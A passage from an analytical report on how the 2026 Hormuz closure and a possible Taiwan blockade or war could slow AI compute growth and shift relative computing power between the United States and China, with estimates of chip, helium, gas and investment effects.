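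The paper identified a loss of investment from the Gulf as the greatest risk. The sovereign wealth funds of the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar hold over $5 trillion, and the loss of oil income could leave them less to invest. But they were putting only tens of billions of dollars a year into AI, while total AI investment was approaching $1 trillion. If AI investment permanently fell by 5%, or $50 billion out of each $1 trillion, and chip purchases fell by the same percentage, the compute stock would never be more than about three weeks behind where it would otherwise have been.

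The Asia Group saw the main danger in the war's effect on the wider economy, which Epoch AI didn't model. Before the war, investors expected central banks to cut interest rates in 2026. By late June, investors faced possible increases instead, and ten-year government bond yields were approaching 4.5%. The five largest technology companies were due to spend about 90% of their operating cash flow on capital investment, so they had little room to absorb higher costs. The Asia Group argued that even a modest rise in borrowing costs could make investors reconsider hundreds of billions of dollars of projects that hadn't started construction.

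It also warned that expensive fuel, electricity and food could turn more people against data centres. Governments might then regulate their construction more strictly.

If higher interest rates reduced chip purchases by 10% but left their growth rate unchanged, the compute stock would never be more than six weeks behind where it would otherwise have been. If higher rates instead lengthened the doubling time from nine months to twelve, the lag would grow by three months every year. The Asia Group's argument therefore depends on whether higher rates would keep slowing investment for years.

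### Investment and chip sales through late 2026

Epoch AI's forecast has held up well so far. In October, it estimated that new computing capacity was still growing about 2.5-fold a year. The computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters. There are some signs of slower growth, but they aren't statistically significant, and Epoch AI says they may reflect a pause between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July.

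These figures don't rule out a small loss, because a 15% drop in chip sales caused by the closure would be well within the margin of error of most of Epoch AI's estimates. Chipmakers' own statements are better evidence that they lost little or no output.

Spending by the leading AI developers also kept rising. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Its spending was growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold.

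Late 2026 is too early for a full test of The Asia Group's argument. Companies order chips and start building data centres long before they use them, so a decision in June 2026 to cancel a future site might not reduce chip sales until 2027 or 2028. SemiAnalysis counted 60 gigawatts of data centres under construction in October, which suggests that companies had not begun to cut back widely, but that total includes projects that developers financed before the war.

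The large technology companies have also become more dependent on borrowing. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Companies in that position have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to keep investing at the same rate, so they are more exposed to high interest rates than they were in April.

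A sharp cut in AI investment could also weaken the economy that funds it. The St. Louis Fed estimated that AI-related investment provided almost 40% of American economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025, according to *Is a compute crunch coming?*. Such a cut could delay AI more than any of the 2026 material shortages, but it would take a much larger shock than investors have absorbed so far.

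### How AI forecasts treat a war over Taiwan

Many AI forecasts either leave out a war over Taiwan or assume AI would cause it. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an online essay, gives several examples from the AI Futures Project and other forecasters. The project's main forecasts don't mention a conflict. In its scenario *AI 2027*, China considers invading or blockading Taiwan only because the United States has more computing power. In another scenario, China blockades the island as late as 2034, after American cyberattacks on its AI projects.

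The essay argues that China could act for older political reasons, before its leaders think much about advanced AI. This became more relevant as some forecasters moved their forecasts for superhuman AI into the 2030s, leaving more time for a war to come first. When the essay appeared, the prediction market Manifold gave a 22% chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The essay calls the 22% figure perhaps a bit high, and neither figure seems to include a blockade.

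A forecast of when AI will reach some level if no war interrupts its development is still useful, as long as the forecaster states that assumption. To account for a war, the forecaster can multiply its probability by the expected delay and add the result to the forecast. If the probability is 37%, a six-month delay would add about two months to the average forecast, and a three-year delay would add about 13 months. Leaving out war is therefore a serious omission only if recovery would take years.

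In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimate a 0.4% chance that AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They multiply the probabilities of ten conditions, including a 70% chance that wars, such as an invasion of Taiwan, won't derail progress and a 95% chance that severe depressions won't. They expect war to become more likely as AI advances, because countries that are falling behind might attack.

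Removing the risk of war would raise the paper's overall probability only from 0.4% to 0.6%. Its 30% risk that war derails AI also seems high if the war causes only a chip shortage. In the paper, derailment means a delay past 2043, and a shortage that set AI back by a year or two in 2028 would leave more than a decade to catch up. The 30% figure is easier to defend if the war also did lasting damage to the world economy.

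### Would losing Taiwan delay AI by 20 months or 15 years?

The Taiwan essay cites one report that estimates other chipmakers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. It also cites a discussion that predicts world microprocessor production would fall to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years".

The 20 months is an estimate of how long rivals would take to match TSMC's technology, and the delay to AI could be shorter or longer. If the world lost 90% of new accelerators for 20 months, its stock of AI compute would end up 16 months behind where it would otherwise have been. But rivals would also need enough fabs and packaging plants to replace TSMC's output. If a war destroyed Taiwan's factories, replacing that output could easily take three years or more.

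After three years, the compute stock would be 24 months behind if the remaining 10% of production had kept growing at the planned rate, and 33 months behind if it hadn't grown at all. Effective compute would lag by anywhere from about eight months, if algorithms kept improving as usual, to 26 months, if algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to the missing compute. A delay of 20 months is therefore plausible after an invasion, but looks too long for a blockade that leaves the fabs intact.

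A delay of 15 years would require much more than the loss of Taiwan. If accelerator production elsewhere stayed at 10% of the prewar level, the compute stock would be about 14 years behind after 15 years. But chip companies and governments would have strong reasons to expand production, and Arizona, South Korea and Japan already have advanced fabs. Production would stay that low only if the war also cut off the machines, materials and engineers that new fabs need, or if a deep depression left nobody able to pay for them.

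The comparison is also unreliable over such a long period. Fifteen years at a nine-month doubling time is 20 doublings, or a millionfold increase in the compute stock. Electricity and money would almost certainly run short long before that, so the compute stock would fall behind this schedule even without a war.

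## Which countries would gain or lose relative computing power?

The Hormuz closure has barely changed which countries have the most AI compute, but it has made Asian chipmakers depend more on American helium and gas. In a blockade of Taiwan, American companies would lose far more new chips than Chinese companies would. This could narrow the American lead, although American companies would still have many more installed chips.

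Relative computing power depends on the compute a country's companies have installed, the new chips they can get, and the country's leverage over other countries' supplies. A single crisis can raise one of these and lower another. Iran has very little AI compute, but closing the Strait of Hormuz gave it leverage over every country that buys from the Gulf. Taiwan installs few of the accelerators it makes, so if its fabs stopped, most of the lost chips would have gone to American data centres. A country that gets fewer chips than it planned can still gain on a rival that loses more.

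### Who was exposed to the Hormuz closure?

In the table, China's gas share comes from Epoch AI, its LNG share from customs data reported by S&P Global, and its helium share from *Beyond export controls*, an analysis by the consultancy Trivium China. Taiwan's helium figure covers all rare gases.

| | Gas share of electricity | Qatar's share of LNG imports before the war | Qatar's share of helium imports before the war |
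|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 40%, from domestic gas | None | Net exporter |
| China | 3% | 31% | Over half |
| Taiwan | 48% | 34% | 88% |
| South Korea | 30–40% | 15% | 65% |
| Japan | 30–40% | About 5% | Unknown, but a key supplier |
| Europe | Under 20% in the EU | 12–14% | Unknown |

The United States was the least exposed, but cheap gas gives its data centres only a small advantage. If electricity prices rose by 70%, as gas prices did in Europe and Asia, running an H100 would cost about $700 more a year, or under 5% of what it can earn in rent. The extra cost could influence where a company builds its next data centre, but it wouldn't make existing ones uncompetitive. American companies also needed new chips from Taiwan and South Korea, where fabs run partly on imported gas.

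Japan's helium imports from Qatar fell by 81% in March from a year earlier, to 8,800 kg, according to Yoshida and Stapczynski in *Japan’s helium imports from Qatar drop as war chokes supply*. That would fill fewer than two of the insulated containers described earlier, down from about nine a year before. Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas supplier, raised its helium prices by an average of over 30% from July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026). Japan's electricity supply was better protected, because the country bought little Qatari natural gas and could use its nuclear reactors.

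Europe lost mainly through higher gas prices, which make new data centres there less attractive. It makes few AI chips, so it had little production to lose. It also kept its strongest source of leverage, ASML's lithography machines, which don't depend on the strait.

### How Iran chose which buyers to favour

If Iran let a fifth of normal traffic through the strait and treated all buyers alike, each would lose four-fifths of the supply it gets by that route. If Iran instead reserved that traffic for a country that normally takes a fifth of the total, that country would keep its full supply while the other buyers were cut off. Selective passage therefore gives other governments a reason to seek Iran's favour, even when total traffic stays the same.

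Iran began offering such exceptions early. On 9 March it promised safer passage to countries that expelled the American and Israeli ambassadors. On 27 March it announced that the strait was closed to ships travelling to or from ports of the United States, Israel and their allies. It let seven stranded Malaysian ships leave on 6 April, and in May it set up the permit authority described earlier.

But Iran's permission to pass gave chipmakers little help. Ships still faced mines and high insurance costs, and most of the missing helium would have come from Qatari gas plants that were damaged or had stopped working.

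China's oil and gas imports fell even though Iran treated it as a friendly country. In April, its crude imports were 20% lower than a year earlier and its gas imports 13% lower, according to Bloomberg's *China’s Energy Imports Plunge as War Chokes Hormuz Shipments* (2026). A tanker takes about three weeks to sail from the Gulf to China, so most of the Gulf oil that arrived in April must have left before the US blockade of Iran began on 13 April. Some of the fall may have been voluntary, because oil was expensive and China had stocks. Energy Connects' *China’s Oil and Gas Imports Shrink on Gulf Turmoil* reports that Beijing let state refiners draw on commercial reserves.

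The LNG figures are weak evidence that Iran favoured China. China received 4.89 million tonnes from Qatar between January and July, 55% less than a year earlier. If deliveries were normal until the last prewar cargoes arrived in mid-March, China received about 14% of its usual amount from then through July. The same calculation for South Korea gives about 6% through September. However, the two periods differ, and the June truce may have helped China as much as Iran did.

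The US blockade of Iran's ports disadvantaged China, which had been by far the largest buyer of Iran's oil. The US Navy could therefore cut off Iranian supplies even to a country that Iran favoured.

### China's dependence on helium

Losing Qatari gas hardly affected electricity for Chinese fabs and data centres. China imports about as much gas by pipeline as by ship, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies. Qatar supplied 31% of the LNG, or roughly 16% of all imported gas. Gas generates about 3% of China's electricity, so even if gas-fired plants burned only imported gas, Qatar would account for about 0.5% of the country's electricity (0.16 × 0.03), compared with 16% in Taiwan.

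China also replaced most of the missing LNG. S&P Global's figures imply that Qatari deliveries fell by about 6.0 million tonnes in the first seven months, while China's total LNG imports fell by only 1.8 million tonnes, or 5%. Additional Russian LNG made up about 0.8 million tonnes of the difference, and other sellers supplied the rest.

Helium was a larger problem. China imported 84.4% of its helium in 2025, according to The Oregon Group, which writes for investors. Trivium China reports that Russia supplied 40% of those imports. Domestic and Russian helium together met about half of China's needs (0.156 + 0.4 × 0.844), and nearly all the rest came from Qatar. China relied on Qatar for a smaller share of its helium than Taiwan or South Korea did, but it entered the crisis with less in storage. Trivium China says the country had no state helium reserve and its fabs weren't known to hold large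 stocks or recycle much. Trivium warned that small Chinese fabs making older chips could run out within weeks, while leading chipmakers elsewhere in Asia might last six months.

In late March, executives at a chip industry fair in Shanghai said tight helium supplies had begun to affect some production (Baptista, 2026). They were describing global technology supply chains, so their comments aren't clear evidence that Chinese fabs lost output, and no large Chinese fab is confirmed to have stopped. A short stoppage at a small fab could easily have gone unreported, but it would have mattered little for AI because the fabs with the least helium mostly make chips for cars, chargers and sensors.

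By the end of June, imported helium in China cost 189 yuan per cubic metre, 130.5% more than just before the war, according to SunSirs. TrendForce's *China Curbs Helium Exports Amid Global Supply Risks* (2026) cites an estimate from the trade publication ESM China that making a 7-nanometre wafer takes around 120 litres of helium. At the June price, the helium for one wafer would cost about 23 yuan, or a little over $3. Even if the estimate is ten times too low, helium would be a small part of the thousands of dollars such a wafer costs to make. A Chinese fab could afford the gas, but it would still need to find a supplier willing to deliver it.

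Russia could have used the shortage to sell China more helium. Its largest helium plant is near the Chinese border, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia introduces helium export controls amid global shortage* (2026), so deliveries can avoid the disrupted straits. But in April Russia began requiring approval from the prime minister or a deputy for helium exports outside the Eurasian Economic Union, a group of former Soviet states. Interfax's *Russian govt brings in temporary authorization procedure for helium exports* (2026) reports that the rule will last until the end of 2027. The rule lets Russia decide which buyers get helium, as Iran decides which ships pass through Hormuz. Sanctions limit this leverage by leaving Russia few large customers besides China.

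China's own ban on helium exports in July was probably defensive. MOFCOM (2026), China's commerce ministry, said the purpose was to secure domestic supply. Gary Ng, an economist at the bank Natixis, gave the same explanation in ABC News' *China blocks exports of helium, key for chipmaking* (2026) and thought the global effect might be small. China makes only 1.6% of the world's helium, but The Oregon Group reports that it had also been reselling Russian helium, some of it to Europe. The ban may therefore have removed more helium from the market than one would expect from China's production.

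### More dependence on the United States

South Korea's chipmakers turned to American helium under contracts that could outlast the crisis. In April, TrendForce reported that Linde and Air Products, which get most of their helium from the United States, had signed additional long-term supply agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix. Both chipmakers accepted higher prices.

Besides helium, South Korea buys crude oil from the United States, which supplied 20% of South Korea's oil imports from January through August, according to The Korea Times' *Saudi crude share of S. Korea's imports falls below 30%* (2026). Saudi Arabia was still the largest supplier, with 29.9%. As described earlier, South Korea and Taiwan had also agreed to buy more American LNG.

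The United States could now threaten to withhold helium or fuel from its Asian chip suppliers, but carrying out the threat would cut off the chips that American AI companies need most. More plausibly, it could gain leverage by deciding who gets supplies first in a shortage. According to Epoch AI, Taiwan's government said early in the war that a "major" LNG-producing country, which it didn't name, had assured it of supplies. Epoch AI thought the US government might step in to protect Taiwanese chip production.

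American LNG terminals were already at capacity, so more cargoes could go to Taiwan only if fewer went elsewhere. Helium sellers had more flexibility because they had cavern storage.

American helium gives the United States less leverage over China. Before the war, China got nearly all its imports from Qatar and Russia, so the United States had little to withhold. It could refuse to replace the missing Qatari helium, but that would give China more reason to rely on Russia and build a reserve. DIGITIMES reported in June that China was already moving to create one.

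### The Gulf states as hosts and funders

The Gulf states suffered both war damage and shipping losses. Iran's strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres destroyed or interrupted existing computing capacity, and could have happened even if the strait had stayed open. The strait's closure reduced oil and gas income and made it harder to bring in heavy equipment. Accelerators usually arrive by air, though, and large transformers could land at Fujairah, outside the strait, and continue by road.

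Iran's threat to destroy Stargate UAE matters most for future sites. If developers cancel a data centre before its chips arrive, they can usually install the chips elsewhere, whereas a missile that hits a finished site destroys them. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the first gigawatt of Stargate UAE could run about 700,000 H100s. Losing them all would be a disaster for the owner, but Broadcom's TPU shipments added about that much computing power every month in the third quarter of 2026. Replacing a site full of newer, more efficient chips might take two or three months of shipments at that rate.

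Even without the war, the region had disadvantages. Amelia Michael, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, has pointed out that the UAE has higher energy costs than the United States, a harsh environment for data centres and a small local workforce. Epoch AI suspects that AI companies planned large sites there partly to win investment from Gulf funds. If so, losing that investment could make them lose interest in the sites.

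Gulf investments in AI reportedly total as much as $300 billion. By 12 March, Saudi Arabia and the UAE had said they didn't plan to change their investment strategies. That was only two weeks into the war, and a fund can delay new commitments without announcing it.

The lost oil and gas sales give a rough idea of the pressure on these funds. The 2.8 billion barrels of oil and 60 billion cubic metres of gas lost by the end of October would have sold for about $220 billion at $70 a barrel and $10 per million British thermal units. That is roughly 4% of the $5 trillion held by the funds of the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar. The true loss to these four countries should be smaller, because Iraq and Iran bore part of it and higher prices raised the value of the oil that was still exported. But the governments may also need money for repairs and defence.

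Pipelines that bypass the strait protected part of Saudi Arabia's and the UAE's income, but not Qatar's or Kuwait's. The UAE, which has the region's most ambitious AI plans, was therefore among the countries best able to keep investing. Spending by OpenAI and Anthropic kept rising through the third quarter, so any reduction in Gulf money had not visibly limited it.

### Would a Taiwan crisis help the United States or China?

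The United States could gain relative computing power because it has a larger stock of installed chips, which would keep working if Taiwan stopped exporting. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* adds that China also depends on Taiwan for much of its computing power. In a war, the United States would almost certainly stop selling chips to China and try harder to prevent smuggling. American companies could still get chips from TSMC's Arizona fabs and Intel, once they had somewhere to package them.

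China might gain relative computing power because its own fabs would probably keep running. The United States could disrupt the fabs' supplies, but the essay argues that it would struggle to stop production without bombing them. China might also gain from a settlement by offering to end a blockade in return for looser export controls, or even access to technology from TSMC and ASML. The essay argues that China would probably gain little from capturing TSMC's fabs, because it would struggle to win the cooperation of the engineers who know how to run them.

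The essay calls these arguments mostly speculation and doesn't model them. A simple example with hypothetical numbers can show what they depend on. Suppose American companies have 100 units of compute and Chinese companies have 15. In a normal year, American companies would add 150 units. Chinese companies would add 20, half from domestic fabs and half from imports. Now suppose a blockade removes 90% of new American supply and all of China's imports for a year.

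| After one year | American compute | Chinese compute | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crisis | 250 | 35 | 7.1 times |
| Blockade, Chinese fabs add 10 units | 115 | 25 | 4.6 times |
| Blockade, Chinese fabs add 30 units | 115 | 45 | 2.6 times |
| Blockade, memory shortage cuts Chinese output to 2 units | 115 | 17 | 6.8 times |

The United States starts with 6.7 times as much compute as China. That ratio falls in the two middle cases and rises slightly when China lacks memory. American compute grows by 15% in all three blockades, so China gains ground if its own, much smaller stock grows by more than 15%, or 2.25 units.

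Over several years, relative computing power depends less on installed chips and more on surviving production. If American supply starts at 15 units a year and Chinese supply at 10, and both double every year, the American lead falls to about 2 to 1 after four years and eventually approaches 1.5 to 1, the ratio of their annual supplies. China could overtake the United States only if it produced more new compute than American companies could get from outside Taiwan. The United States could recover quickly if the blockade ended with Taiwan's fabs intact, because it would regain far more supply than China.

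The outcome therefore depends on four quantities:

- **China's chip imports**, including smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The more China relies on them, the more it loses.
- **China's domestic output**, counted in working accelerators. The number of wafers can mislead, because many chips on a wafer may be defective.
- **China's memory supply.** US export controls restrict sales of HBM to China, and its own memory makers are still trying to catch up. A processor without enough memory is of little use for AI.
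- **Production and packaging outside Taiwan**, including Arizona, Intel and Samsung. Until Arizona can package its own chips, American companies might get even less than the 10% in the example.

South Korea could gain leverage from its memory chips. If TSMC's packaging plants were cut off, SK Hynix and Samsung would have large amounts of HBM and few customers they were permitted to sell to. China would want to buy it, and the United States would want South Korea to refuse. If South Korea enforced the export controls strictly, it could keep China close to the last row of the table, at considerable cost to the two companies.

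Counting chips also leaves out how well companies use them. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that Chinese research shifted towards methods that save computing power after the 2022 US export controls. That experience could help Chinese developers in a shortage. But much of the benefit would reach both countries, because Chinese developers publish many of their models and methods, and American researchers use Chinese open models about as readily as Chinese researchers do.

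If the war spread to attacks on both countries' fabs, nobody would be making many advanced chips, and America's larger stock of existing chips would again matter most. American data centres could then become targets too.

### Could a blockade at Malacca stop China's fabs?

A distant blockade would stop ships bound for China far from its coast, where the US Navy would face less danger from Chinese missiles. The obvious place is the Strait of Malacca, which carried about 16 million barrels of oil a day in 2023 (Wood 2026, *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power*). The navy would also have to watch the Sunda and Lombok straits, which China's ships could use to avoid Malacca.

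It would then have to distinguish cargoes bound for China from those bound for Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which travel through the same waters. BOFIT notes that ships in Southeast Asia often transfer oil to one another to hide its origin. They could hide its destination the same way.

A successful blockade would seriously damage China's economy. Imports cover over 70% of China's oil demand, according to OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, and the Middle East normally supplies about half of China's crude imports. A blockade of Middle Eastern oil would therefore remove at least a third of China's supply. China had about a billion barrels in reserve before the war, enough to replace that oil for nearly six months at the import rate of April 2025. Russia also sold China 2.2 million barrels a day in 2024, and much of that arrives by pipeline or from Russia's Pacific coast.

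The effect on chip production would be much slower and smaller. Chinese fabs get most of their electricity from domestic coal, hydropower, wind, solar and nuclear power. Gas from Russia and Central Asia would still arrive by pipeline, although Energy Connects reports that the pipelines were already full in spring 2026. Russian helium could come overland. Many of the machines and chemicals China buys from Japan and South Korea don't pass through Malacca.

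China's fabs would still need solvents and other products made from oil, but in such small amounts that the government could easily reserve enough for them. Indirect effects, such as transport problems or a recession that left less money for new plants, would hurt them more. These effects could slow China's expansion over a year or more, but they wouldn't shut down its existing fabs within weeks.

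To stop those fabs sooner, the United States would need Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands to cut off photoresist, spare parts and maintenance engineers. Those governments could do that through export controls, without stopping ships at Malacca. China could respond by withholding materials such as tungsten, which its neighbours' fabs also need.
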